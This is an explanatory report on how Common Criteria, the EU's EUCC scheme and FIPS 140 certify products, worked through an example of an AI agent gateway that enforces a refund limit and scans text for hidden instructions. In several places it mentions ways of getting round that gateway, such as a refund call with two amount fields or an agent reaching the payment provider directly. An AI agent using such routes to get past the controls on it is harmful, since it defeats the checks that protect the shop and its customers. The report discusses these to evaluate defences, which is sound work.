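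EAL7 ties the model more closely to the product by requiring the developer to add a formal specification of the interfaces (ADV_FSP.6) and a formal presentation of the high-level design (ADV_TDS.6), and to show formally that they correspond. As at EAL6, the developer must map all the code to the design (ADV_IMP.2) but does not have to prove that the code matches it. In 2022 CCMB wrote that EAL7 was practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. The amount check alone could be such a product, but a gateway that also scans text for hidden instructions could not easily be one, because a proof would need a formal definition of a malicious instruction and nobody has one.

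### A weak target at a high level

None of the seven levels requires an ambitious security target. A vendor could write one that covers only administrator authentication and logging, then pay for an EAL4 evaluation of those two functions. The certificate would be genuine, but the evaluators would have had no reason to test the gateway with a $450 refund.

In the well-known case of Microsoft's Windows 2000, the United States scheme confirmed in October 2002 that the operating system met EAL4 and conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Mike Nash, a Microsoft vice president, called this "the highest level of security evaluation" any operating system had yet achieved, with the broadest set of real-world scenarios.

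In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, read the same result as rigorous government confirmation that Windows security was inadequate. He pointed to the profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. He took this to mean that users should keep the machine off the internet, not run email, and install no software from developers they did not fully trust. He argued that a high EAL on such a profile gave strong confidence only that the product met an inadequate set of requirements. A buyer who sees an EAL without its requirements learns "absolutely nothing useful", he wrote. For example, a vendor could get an EAL4 evaluation for software that very reliably paints the screen red, but the software would not help a customer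 who needs a black screen.

The official record supports the criticism of the requirements. NIAP's *Validation Report, Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) states that the system is for use in "a relatively benign environment". Everything on the network is supposed to operate under the same security rules and a single management, which rules out an open connection to the internet. Administrators are assumed to be honest and competent. The report places slightly less trust in ordinary users than Shapiro's quotation suggests, since it states that some may try to get around the controls.

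Shapiro's criticism of the level itself went too far. Shapiro wrote that EAL4 does not require evaluators to examine the software at all and gives no information about its quality. Jarvis replied that this was false, because evaluators at EAL4 had to analyse part of the code. According to NIAP, the laboratory that tested Windows 2000 also ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations, ran the manual tests, and devised further tests for areas where it found Microsoft's own coverage missing or inadequate. At least under the current text, EAL1 does not require the vendor to take part, so Shapiro's joke that it means "the vendor showed up for the meeting" overstates the requirement.

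Jarvis's main defence was that the security target is public, so anyone could read Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) to see what the evaluation covered. Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements were not enough for a computer on the internet, and noted that they went back to a 1985 United States defence standard, but knew of nobody who had said they were enough. The framework is not at fault if people compare products by EAL alone.

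This defends Common Criteria well, but not the label. The protection profile is public too, so Shapiro could find the weakness there and quote it, which an outsider could not do with a vendor's private checklist. But the buyers who most need help are the least likely to read a security target, and "EAL4" was the part that reached them. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a more careful reading, in which a buyer can be more confident that an EAL4 product performs as advertised than an EAL2 product, though it "will not necessarily provide more security". The introduction to the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), now makes much the same point. It warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can produce meaningless results, and advises buyers to check which properties and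 methods an evaluation used.

### Adding to a level and subtracting from it

A vendor may strengthen an EAL by adding a component or by replacing one with a stronger version from the same family. Common Criteria calls this augmentation, and the vendor has to justify what the addition contributes. Windows 2000, for example, met EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.3, a component on finding and fixing flaws systematically. Components on fixing flaws are a common addition because none of the seven levels includes one. Even an EAL7 evaluation could therefore leave out how the vendor handles flaws reported afterward. An agent gateway has to keep up with new attacks, so adding such a component may be more useful than moving up a level.

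CCMB states that an EAL minus one of its components is not a valid claim. For example, a vendor whose product meets all of EAL4 except the part about source code cannot claim "EAL4 without code review". It may claim EAL3 if the product meets all of that level's requirements.

This rule, together with the contents of EAL1, is enough to test the EALs that OSSASAI prints as suggestions beside its own levels.

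- **L1 with EAL1–2.** EAL1 requires independent testing and a vulnerability survey, both by an evaluator. L1 requires neither, so an L1 self-assessment falls short of the lowest EAL there is. Calling it "EAL1 without the laboratory" would be a subtraction.
- **L2 with EAL3–4.** OSSASAI describes the approach at these EALs as "Methodically tested and reviewed", but L2 still accepts a self-assessment. It also does not require the modular design or the source code that evaluators study at EAL4. The threats don't match either. OSSASAI aims L2 at targeted attackers and organised crime, whereas an EAL3 product has only had to resist attacks of Basic potential.
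- **L3 with EAL5–6.** This is the closest match, since L3 requires an outside assessor, yearly penetration tests and formal proofs. On proofs it goes beyond EAL5, which has no formal model. But L3 does not ask for semi-formal design documents or a mapping from code to design. Its penetration tests have no grade of attack potential, so a buyer cannot tell whether the testers matched the nation-state attackers that OSSASAI has in mind for this level.

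OSSASAI also handles gaps differently. Its conformance statement can list exceptions, which is more informative than leaving them out and sensible for a self-declared tier. But an EAL allows no exceptions, so the two schemes' levels cannot be equivalent.

The column lists levels, so the accurate entry for L1 and L2 is "none". It would mislead less if it named kinds of evidence instead. A vendor could then say that it has documented tests of the refund limit, the kind of evidence ATE_FUN.1 requires, and that no laboratory has confirmed them. Buyers would know what evidence exists and what is missing.

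### Why the United States moved to exact conformance

The United States scheme, which oversaw the Windows 2000 evaluation, no longer evaluates products to an EAL of the vendor's choosing. It now requires exact conformance to a protection profile it has approved, which means the security target takes all its requirements from the profile and the vendor cannot add or drop any. CCMB says this rule stops an evaluation from exceeding the scope of its conformance claim.

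Much of the case for the change rests on the problems above. The vendor can choose the requirements for an EAL evaluation, so two products at the same level may have little in common. The evaluator also decides a good deal, including which code to read, so two laboratories may treat the same product differently. The evidence is also expensive. Shapiro estimated that Microsoft spent millions of dollars on documentation for Windows 2000, for a result that had little relevance to use on the internet. A government that buys thousands of products has good reason to prefer a fixed list of requirements and tests that any laboratory can repeat.

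The profile therefore comes with evaluation activities, instructions for checking individual security functions. For a refund limit, the evaluator might have to send calls for $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01, then disconnect the rule store and confirm that the gateway refuses every call. Every laboratory would run the same tests, so a buyer could compare the results. The activity might also include a call with two amount fields, but only if someone had thought of it when writing the profile.

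atsec (2023), an evaluation laboratory, accordingly calls exact conformance a specification-based approach and contrasts it with the attack-based approach that uses EALs. Exact conformance gives more comparable results, while an attack-based evaluation at a high level gives skilled evaluators more room to find what nobody anticipated. For claim 6, that one vendor's tier means the same as another's, the specification-based approach is clearly better. For claim 5, on skilled attackers, the evidence from an EAL5 or EAL6 evaluation would be stronger. The two can overlap, as atsec notes that an EAL evaluation may use exact conformance where appropriate. In that case the vendor cannot augment the EAL.

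Exact conformance also makes evaluation depend on having a suitable profile. CCUF (2026), a forum for Common Criteria users, lists technical communities that work on profiles for network devices, databases, application software and several other kinds of product, but not agent gateways. The forum did plan to discuss artificial intelligence as a possible area for a new community. Until someone writes a suitable profile, a gateway vendor has to either write its own security target and choose an EAL, in a country whose scheme still accepts that, or fit its product into a profile for another kind of product.

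### What the 2026 edition changes

ISO and IEC published a new edition of the standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in April and May 2026, but it changes almost nothing about the EALs. SIST's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the Slovenian adoption of Part 5, lists only a terminology review and corrections. Its table of components has the same entries for all seven levels as CC:2022, and it keeps the rule against subtracting a component. CC:2022 gave EAL5 two names, "semi-formally verified designed and tested" and "semi-formally designed and tested", and the new edition uses the shorter one.

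The new Part 1 revises how a security target claims conformance to a package of requirements and makes the rules for combining profile modules more accurate. The new Part 3 adds a missing developer action to the component on formal models, which affects EAL6 and EAL7. The assurance components are unchanged for a gateway vendor aiming at EAL2 or EAL4.

Evaluators had to apply CCMB's 263-page *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) alongside the standard. CCUF reported considerable difficulty doing this in ongoing evaluations and asked for the revised edition as early as possible. Under the transition policy that atsec summarises, laboratories may also start exact-conformance evaluations under the 2017 edition until the end of December 2026, and may use profiles written for that edition until the end of 2027. A certificate from this period therefore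 needs to show its edition as well as its level.

The new edition does not settle how to evaluate AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the standard, reported in March that separate projects are addressing this. ISO/IEC 26160 is meant to extend the standard to AI functions. Another project is drafting an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, but that scale would not transfer directly to malicious instructions in text. The group is also studying whether the target of evaluation, a concept built around a product on the customer's premises, fits cloud services and AI. This matters for any gateway that a vendor runs as a cloud service and updates without asking its customers, because the version a laboratory examined may no longer be in use when a buyer reads the certificate.

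## Who decides that a product has earned its Common Criteria certificate?

A certification body decides after reviewing a laboratory's report, and it relies mostly on the laboratory's tests. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory and often the certification body too. Very little of this arrangement comes from Common Criteria itself. The standard recommends evaluating products within a scheme, a set of rules with an authority to run them, but it sets no requirements for schemes and treats certification as outside its scope.

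### From application to certificate

Suppose the vendor of the refund gateway wants an EAL2 certificate. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology that accompanies the standard, defines four roles. A sponsor orders the evaluation, a developer makes the product, an evaluator examines it, and an evaluation authority runs the scheme, monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate. The gateway vendor can be both sponsor and developer, but no organisation may combine any other roles, to prevent undue influence.

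The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to be lenient. Some certification bodies also charge the vendor a fee, and laboratories normally pay the accreditation body that assesses them. Before the formal work begins, the laboratory typically estimates whether the evaluation is likely to succeed. The vendor then submits gateway version 4.1 with its security target, manuals, design documents and test results. Evaluators may read drafts to find problems early, but they can base verdicts only on formally issued versions.

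The methodology divides the evaluation into small work units and gives its verbs fixed meanings. "Check" means make a simple comparison, such as whether the security target gives a version number, while "examine" requires expertise, for instance to judge whether the design lets a caller get round the refund limit. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and becomes a pass or a fail, and one fail fails the whole evaluation. If the gateway forwards a $450 refund, the evaluator writes an observation report that describes the problem, its severity and who has to resolve it. The vendor can then fix the gateway and resubmit it. Much of the benefit of an evaluation may come from these repairs, which a buyer who sees only the final pass would not know about.

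Finally, the laboratory sends an evaluation technical report to the certification body, which confirms or rejects the overall verdict, mainly by reviewing documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which created the EU's Common Criteria scheme, requires the certification body to verify that the report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly.

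Each party can make mistakes that another party has a chance of catching:

| Party | Possible mistake | Who may catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supplies design documents for version 4.0 with the software for version 4.1 | The laboratory, which has to keep track of versions |
| Laboratory | Passes a requirement without doing all the work units | The certification body, when it compares the report with the evidence |
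| Laboratory | Assigns evaluators who do not understand this kind of product | The certification body or the accreditation body |
| Certification body | Approves a report whose conclusions do not follow from the evidence | The accreditation body or, in some schemes, certifiers from other countries |
| Accreditation body | Accredits a laboratory for work it cannot do | Other countries' accreditation bodies |

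These checks are better at catching careless or dishonest work than at catching the absence of a test nobody thought to run. If the evaluators never considered sending a call with two amount fields, their report could still be complete and consistent, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with it.

No one in this sequence visits the shop either. Under Common Criteria, the buyer must check that the threats in the security target match its own, that its operating environment meets the stated conditions, and that its staff follow the evaluated guidance. If any of these is untrue, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. A shop whose agent can reach the payment provider directly would fail the environment check, even if the laboratory and the certification body had done their jobs well.

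### Three standards for competence

Common Criteria does not specify how competent an evaluator must be. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 19896-3, but notes that this standard covers only basic knowledge of the methodology, not how to assess someone's knowledge of a particular type of product. Schemes therefore rely on three general standards, none specific to computer security.

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to all testing and calibration laboratories. It requires them to act impartially, employ competent staff, use suitable methods, and keep records good enough for someone to repeat the work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in *Accreditation of ITSEFs for the EUCC* (2025) that the standard covers such a wide range of testing that accreditation bodies need an interpretation for security laboratories. (ITSEF is the EU's term for a laboratory that evaluates IT security.) A supplement adds requirements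 specific to Common Criteria. These include rules on conflicts of interest, such as a ban on evaluating a protection profile that one has also developed, according to the standards retailer iTeh's summary of *ISO/IEC TS 23532-1:2021*.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products. As Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012* notes, these can be government agencies or private organisations. Under the standard, a person who evaluated the gateway cannot also decide whether to certify it. The certification body also cannot certify a product that it designed or provided consultancy on. After issuing a certificate, it must act if the product stops meeting the requirements.

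ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies. iTeh's summary of *EN ISO/IEC 17011:2017* lists assessor competence, impartiality safeguards, risk-based assessment programmes and consistent decisions. An accreditation body may not sell the kind of testing or certification it accredits, because it would then be judging its competitors.

Porres (2024), from Spain's accreditation body, told colleagues that the requirements on a single subject were spread across several documents, in an order that did not suit an assessment, so the Spanish team wrote its own checklist. The points to examine in a certification body included how it selects laboratories, how it monitors products after certification, and the rules for outsourcing to a laboratory in the same legal entity. Blot (2024), in *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC Scheme*, quotes the EU requirement that testing and certification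 bodies operate independently of each other. Evidently they can do so within one legal entity, which is a weaker separation than many buyers would assume.

Accreditation bodies also have to be assessed, and in Europe their peers do this rather than a higher authority. According to European Accreditation's *EA Annual Report 2025* (2026), each member state has one non-profit national accreditation body, and these bodies evaluate one another and sign an agreement to recognise one another's work. The agreement is divided by activity, and the *EA Report to IAF ILAC and REGIONS June 2025* (2025) lists testing and product certification as separate scopes.

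### What other countries recognise

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member countries recognise certificates from one another's schemes, which can spare a vendor from paying for a new evaluation in every country where it sells. Some members, called "certificate consuming" participants, accept certificates but don't issue their own. Cyprus joined as one in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

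Certificates are recognized only up to a low level of assurance. Germany's certification body, BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the current arrangement, ratified in September 2014, covers product certificates if the evaluation strictly follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes for a class of products. Otherwise, recognition covers only assurance components up to EAL2 and components on fixing flaws.

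CCUF lists no such community for agent gateways, so EAL2 is the practical limit for a gateway with its own security target. If the vendor paid for EAL4 in Germany, the CCRA would not oblige other members to recognise the extra work, including the source code review. The vendor might do better to choose EAL2 with a flaw remediation component, since the CCRA covers both.

The limit makes some sense given how much judgement the higher levels require. A foreign government that accepted an EAL4 result would have to trust the evaluators' choice of which code to read. Governments can agree more easily on a collaborative profile, which leaves less to the evaluators' judgement. But this also means that international recognition covers only the shallower part of a deep evaluation.

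### The European scheme

The EU's scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the national schemes for the products it covers. EU law allows some cybersecurity schemes to accept self-assessment, but the European Commission excluded it from EUCC. A certificate's level, "substantial" or "high", depends on the vulnerability analysis component, AVA_VAN.

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | EALs that include it | Who may certify |
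|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 | EAL1 to EAL3 | An accredited certification body, using an accredited laboratory |
| High | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 | EAL4 to EAL7 | The same, but a national authority must also authorise both |

"Substantial" is a generous label for AVA_VAN.1, under which evaluators mainly look for publicly known weaknesses. The EUCC label must show the AVA_VAN number next to the level, so a careful buyer can tell AVA_VAN.1 from higher numbers. Before a national authority authorises a laboratory or certification body for "high", it must at least interview that organisation's staff and review a pilot project. Other certification bodies also assess those working at this level at least every five years, and ENISA, which runs the scheme's website, publishes the reports, including unfavourable ones.

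EUCC also limits the support a certificate can give to claim 5, that the gateway withstands a skilled attacker. AVA_VAN.4 and 5, which test resistance to attackers of Moderate and High potential, are normally available only for two technical domains (smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes) and for products covered by certain listed profiles. Any other product needs an exception from the national authority. A gateway sold as software would therefore usually stop at AVA_VAN.3, or Enhanced-Basic, even though its certificate would be labelled "high".

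#### Keeping a certificate

An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years. The vendor must promise that every product it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated, and it may advertise only what the certificate covers. A certificate for version 4.1 of the gateway does not automatically cover version 4.2.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) distinguishes minor from major changes to a certified product. A minor change does not reduce the certificate's assurance, and the certification body can handle it without re-evaluating the security functions. A major change may reduce that assurance and should lead to a re-evaluation. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. The regulation's examples of major changes include a fix for an exploitable vulnerability, which is awkward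 for a vendor that wants to respond quickly to new attacks. An unchanged gateway may also need reassessment if the threats around it change.

If a researcher tells the vendor about the trick with two amount fields, the vendor must record the report and analyse how the flaw affects the certified gateway. If the flaw probably breaks conformity with the certificate, the vendor must send an analysis to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. If the flaw is exploitable but fixable, the vendor proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. If only an attacker stronger than those covered by the certificate could exploit the flaw, it counts as residual and the certificate can stand.

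For other breaches, the vendor has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. If it does not, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. During a suspension, the vendor must stop advertising the product as certified and tell its purchasers about the suspension and, within limits, the reasons for it.

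National authorities must also sample at least 4% of certificates each year, selected according to risk. Random sampling at that rate would reach only about one certificate in five during a five-year life, so most monitoring depends on vendors, certification bodies and complaints. If a laboratory or certification body has broken the rules, the authority must identify the certificates that may be affected and can have another laboratory repeat some of the work. The certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. EUCC is too new for anyone to know how firmly authorities will use these powers.

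ENISA publishes every certificate with its status, the certification report and the versions covered. Under the December 2025 amendment, it must also publish the security target. A buyer can therefore check whether the requirements included the refund limit and whether the assumptions rule out the buyer's own situation, as in the Windows 2000 case. This information is public mainly because the scheme has a register and someone is required to maintain it.

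### Card terminals that were "evaluated"

The Common Criteria name can also appear on a product that no scheme has certified. This happened in the 2000s with the terminals that customers in British shops used to enter their PINs. The banks' trade association, APACS, had a proper protection profile for these devices. According to the version history in APACS (2003), the IT company Logica wrote the first version, and APACS later amended it after product developers reviewed it. A terminal made by Ingenico then passed what APACS called a Common Criteria evaluation.

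Security researchers at the University of Cambridge found that an attacker could nevertheless capture the card details and PIN by tapping the connection between card and terminal. In February 2008 the BBC broadcast a demonstration in a real shop, in which the researchers obtained a consenting journalist's details. They had also asked to see the evaluation report. According to Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, APACS and the card company Visa refused to disclose it. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the UK's Common Criteria scheme, had not heard of the evaluation.

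GCHQ explained that mutual recognition requires a certified product to have a public report. The Ingenico terminal had none because it was only "evaluated", not "certified". APACS had itself approved the terminal, using a secret report from a laboratory that it would not name. The laboratory held a licence from some country's certification body, and APACS said that revoking it was up to that body. But APACS also refused to name the country, so the researchers could not tell which body to complain to.

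GCHQ objected only when a product was falsely called "certified" and accepted the term "evaluated". Few buyers would notice the difference. Even the official Common Criteria website listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". The researchers reported that expert witnesses in a court case had relied on a terminal being "certified". They proposed that certification bodies register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and take action against anyone who used it for a product that had not gone through the full process.

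Certification might not have kept the terminal out of shops. The researchers doubted that any small, cheap device could meet the profile's requirements, and a certification body could have missed this too. But it would have had to review the security target and the testing, publish a report that buyers could read, and withdraw the certificate if necessary. Instead, APACS, the banks' own association, decided whether the banks' terminals were good enough.

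A gateway vendor could try something similar today by paying an accredited laboratory for a private evaluation at EAL2 and advertising the gateway as "Common Criteria evaluated". That would leave out the evaluation authority, one of the four roles in the methodology, but the standard only recommends working within a scheme. EUCC's advertising promises would not bind this vendor, because they apply to vendors that seek a certificate. A buyer could still check whether the gateway is certified by looking for it and its version in the public list of certified products.

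## What does a FIPS 140 validation cover, and what does it leave out?

A FIPS 140 validation covers only a cryptographic module, which encrypts and signs data and manages keys. In an agent gateway, this module is usually a small component, often written by another company. The validation leaves out the rest of the gateway, including the code that approves or rejects refunds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the FIPS 140 validation programme. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the programme (CMVP) has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began, and more than 1,000 were active in April 2026. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require cryptographic protection, and NIST treats data protected by any other module as "unprotected plaintext". A gateway vendor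 that wants federal customers therefore has a strong commercial reason to use a validated module.

### The cryptographic boundary

The cryptographic boundary is the line that fixes which parts belong to the module. Suppose the refund gateway signs its receipts with a validated software library. Each receipt then takes five steps:

1. The gateway decides whether to allow the call.
2. The gateway writes a receipt with the call, the decision and the outcome.
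3. The gateway adds a hash of the previous receipt, to form a chain.
4. The library signs the result with a secret key.
5. The gateway stores the signed receipt.

Only step 4 happens entirely inside the boundary. The library may also compute the hash in step 3, but the gateway selects the data to hash.

Vendors have good reasons to keep the module boundary small. A small module takes less work to test, and the vendor can change the rest of the product without changing the module. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a set of slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, recommends the "smallest usable boundary" and warns that a larger one earns no extra credit. But a vendor that follows this advice gets a certificate that covers as little of the product as possible.

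For some products, the module is the whole device. NIST's lists of modules under test or review include encrypted drives, routers, military radios and the security devices inside postage meters. An agent gateway is mostly ordinary software that makes decisions, so treating the whole gateway as a module would be odd.

### Four levels and eleven areas

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790. NIST lists 11 areas of requirements. Three concern what the module is and who may use it: its specification, its interfaces, and its roles, services and authentication. Five concern protection against attack: software and firmware security, the operating environment, physical security, non-invasive security (against attacks such as measuring power use), and mitigation of other attacks. The remaining three are the management of keys and other sensitive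 values, self-tests, and life-cycle assurance, which covers how the vendor develops and maintains the module.

The standard has four security levels, each with stricter requirements than the one below. Lawlor notes that hardware modules need measures such as physical testing and tamper seals from Level 2 upwards. If someone opens a Level 2 signing device to get at its keys, the broken seal should show it. A module can also reach a higher level in one area than it does overall. For example, Apple labels a key store under review "SL2/PHY3", which means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. Most software libraries hold Level 1 certificates, since they have no case to seal.

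These levels differ in kind from the Common Criteria EALs, so Level 3 and EAL3 are not equivalent. To move from Level 1 to Level 2, a vendor has to build something extra into the module, whereas a product may move from EAL2 to EAL4 unchanged while the laboratory reads more of its design and code. The distinction is not perfect, because life-cycle assurance in FIPS 140 is partly about the vendor's documents and procedures.

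FIPS 140 resembles Agent Control Protocol in this respect, but an accredited laboratory tests every FIPS 140 module, even at Level 1, and the government reviews it.

### From algorithm tests to certificate

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the process, in which two components need their own validation before the laboratory can finish its work on the module.

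The first part of a validation is algorithm testing. The tester runs each algorithm on test vectors like those of Agent Control Protocol, but here the vendor's own report of its score is not enough. Lawlor explains that anyone may practise on NIST's demonstration server, but only accredited organisations may use the server that issues certificates.

The second is the entropy source, which supplies the randomness for making keys. If its output is predictable, an attacker may be able to reproduce the gateway's signing key and forge receipts that pass every check. The laboratory submits samples of the source's raw output with a written analysis, and two CMVP reviewers check the documents. Since April 2022, vendors have been able to get separate certificates for entropy sources, and other vendors may reuse some of these certificates.

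The laboratory then tests the module itself using a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, which turns each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module. For each statement, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. The laboratory must answer every item separately. If the module fails one, the vendor has to fix it and resubmit, since the programme does not accept partial conformance. This process is closer to exact conformance under Common Criteria than to an attack-based evaluation, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as exact conformance.

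A US government programme, NVLAP, accredits the laboratories, and individual testers must pass an exam. Lawlor counted 23 laboratories worldwide in October 2025 and estimated that only about 15 people worked in the CMVP. CMVP reviewers read the laboratory's report and send comments, which the laboratory answers after consulting the vendor if necessary. If the laboratory does not answer for 180 days, the CMVP normally drops the module. Once the reviewers are satisfied, they issue a certificate number and publish an online entry with the module's version, the environments in which the laboratory tested it, and a security policy that explains how to operate it.

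NIST charges $16,000 to review a new Level 1 module and $19,000 at Level 4, plus $3,000 or $4,000 if the report needs unusual effort. The Level 1 fee was $8,000 in October 2021. A new entropy source costs another $5,500. Canada charges nothing, but the laboratory bills separately, and Lawlor says its fees can be significant.

### Modules under test and in process

NIST publishes two online lists of modules that have not finished validation. A vendor can appear on these lists long before it has a certificate, and being listed is not evidence that its module meets the standard.

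The Implementation Under Test list names modules at a laboratory. NIST describes it as "a marketing service for vendors" and has no detailed information about the modules on it. To get on the list, a vendor must have a contract with a laboratory and deliver the module and its documents. On 28 November 2026 the list had 226 modules. According to the 2025 manual, entries expire after 18 months, but some on the November list dated from March 2024. A vendor could therefore have pointed customers to its entry for more than two and a half years without submitting a test report.

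The Modules In Process list covers the next stage, when the CMVP has the laboratory's report. It had 181 modules on 26 November 2026, eight of them unnamed at the vendors' request. These modules have passed the laboratory's tests, and the laboratory has recommended them for validation. But reviewers may still ask for more testing, and NIST's *Modules In Process* warns that a listing does not guarantee validation.

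#### How long it takes

Waits for FIPS 140 validation were recently very long. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, reports government waiting times from a monitoring project. For FIPS 140-3 modules, they rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024. In October 2025, Lawlor estimated that a typical Level 1 validation took about a year, including two to four months of actual testing. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module had spent at least 341 days on the In Process list when it reached its final stage in May 2026, including 250 days waiting for a review to begin.

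The queue now looks much shorter. NIST does not give an average wait, but its list shows when each module entered its current stage. On 26 November 2026, thirteen of the named modules were waiting for a reviewer. Nine had joined that stage within the previous month, and the other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been there since 2025. Every module under review had entered that stage on or after 30 July. This fits the plan the CMVP gave laboratories in October 2025, which was to clear the queue by mid-2026 with faster, more focused reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. A new applicant can probably expect to wait months rather than years, though rounds of comments can still add a lot of time.

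Faster reviews may also be shallower, and a Level 1 software library is the kind of module a gateway vendor is likely to use. NIST is also working on automating parts of the process, which could save time without lowering the standard of review. In April 2026, atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* still described a demonstration server and a roadmap for adoption.

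### Interim certificates and the end of FIPS 140-2

In 2024 the CMVP openly accepted less assurance in order to issue validations faster. It offered interim validations for modules that laboratories had submitted before 1 January 2024, relying more on the laboratory's work and doing less checking of its own. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of five, and the vendor can convert it into a full one with a further submission. The laboratory atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* attributes the "reduced assurance" of these certificates to less rigorous review.

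NIST says the interim option "greatly ramped up" its processing, but Lawlor wrote that it had not significantly shortened timelines. The first interim certificates reached the end of their two-year term in June 2026. A buyer who finds a certificate from this period should check whether it is interim and, if so, whether the vendor has converted it.

The CMVP had stopped accepting new modules under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, by April 2022, but NIST let federal agencies keep buying modules validated under it for new systems through 21 September 2026. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were then to move to the historical list.

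NIST's *Validated Modules* explains the three statuses a certificate can have. Agencies may use a module with an active certificate in any system. They should not put a module with a historical certificate in new systems, but they may keep it in existing ones after weighing the risk. They may no longer use a module whose certificate has been revoked. A certificate becomes historical when it expires or when NIST retires an algorithm that the module relies on. It can also become historical because the certificate of another module that the module depends on has become historical.

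A gateway vendor's true statement can therefore become outdated even if the product doesn't change. Under NIST's timetable, a vendor whose receipts rely on a FIPS 140-2 module could offer its gateway for new federal systems in August 2026 but not in October.

### What a code change does to a certificate

A certificate applies to particular versions of a module. If the vendor changes the module's code, the new version is not validated until a laboratory has examined the change and the CMVP has accepted the result. How much work this takes depends on the change:

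| What changes | What the laboratory does | What happens to the certificate | NIST's basic fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the module's security | Confirms this and repeats the tests that the change affects | The CMVP adds the new version | $2,500 |
| A fix for a publicly catalogued vulnerability | Confirms that the vendor changed nothing else, then runs the affected tests and a short set of standard ones | The CMVP adds the fixed version and normally removes the vulnerable one | $2,500 |
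| Less than 30% of the module's security features, in each of several categories | Runs the affected tests and the full set of standard ones, under the latest guidance | The CMVP issues a new certificate with a new expiry date | $5,500 |
| More than that | Tests the module as if it were new | The CMVP issues a new certificate | $16,000 to $19,000 |
| Only the gateway around the module | Nothing | Nothing | None |

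The process for validating vulnerability fixes is meant to be quick, but there is still a gap between the release of a fix and the update to the certificate. During that time, a customer can run either the validated version with a known vulnerability or the fixed version without a validation. The fixed version is usually the better choice for security, but a customer who has to satisfy an auditor may hesitate to use it. Once the certificate is updated, the old version in effect loses its validation, unless the vendor can show that users can avoid the problem by following the security policy.

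The last row matters most for an agent gateway. The vendor could rewrite the refund rule, or introduce the flaw with two amount fields, without affecting the certificate. That is reasonable, because nobody tested those parts. By contrast, a new release of a gateway certified under EUCC would need an assessment.

A certificate also names the operating systems and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module. A vendor may affirm that the module works in other environments without laboratory testing. The security policy lists these environments as "vendor affirmed", so even FIPS 140 allows some self-declaration, but a careful reader can distinguish it from a tested result.

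### "Validated", "compliant" and "inside"

Product pages use several phrases that sound alike. NIST distinguishes them as follows, though a buyer would have to know where to look:

| Phrase | What it means for the refund gateway | What a buyer can look up |
|---|---|---|
| "FIPS 140-3 validated" | A laboratory tested the module, and the CMVP confirmed the results. | The module's certificate number, version and status |
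| "Uses a validated module" | The signing library has a certificate, but the gateway does not. | The library's certificate |
| "FIPS 140-3 compliant" | The vendor believes that it meets the requirements, but has not been through validation. | No certificate for the claim itself |
| "Uses validated algorithms" | The algorithms gave the right answers, but the module around them may have no certificate. | Algorithm certificates only |

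"Compliant" is a vendor's own declaration, while "validated" refers to a process that takes months and costs tens of thousands of dollars. A vendor that embeds a validated module may also advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", which is better because it suggests that only a component is validated. But NIST's explanation of "compliant" mentions this phrase too, so asking for the certificate number is safer than relying on the wording.

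NIST also advises buyers to request a signed letter in which the vendor gives the certificate number and states that the module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. The buyer can then compare the letter with the online entry, and if the two don't match, the product is not a validated solution. The entry shows whether the library has a certificate, but the buyer still has to rely on the vendor's statement that the gateway uses that library for all its cryptography.

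### What a validated module adds to signed receipts

For a FIPS 140 validation to cover a gateway's receipt signing with a Level 1 library, the validation must be active, the library must run in a tested environment, and the signing algorithm must be approved. The algorithm needs checking because a validated module can also contain algorithms that the CMVP has not tested.

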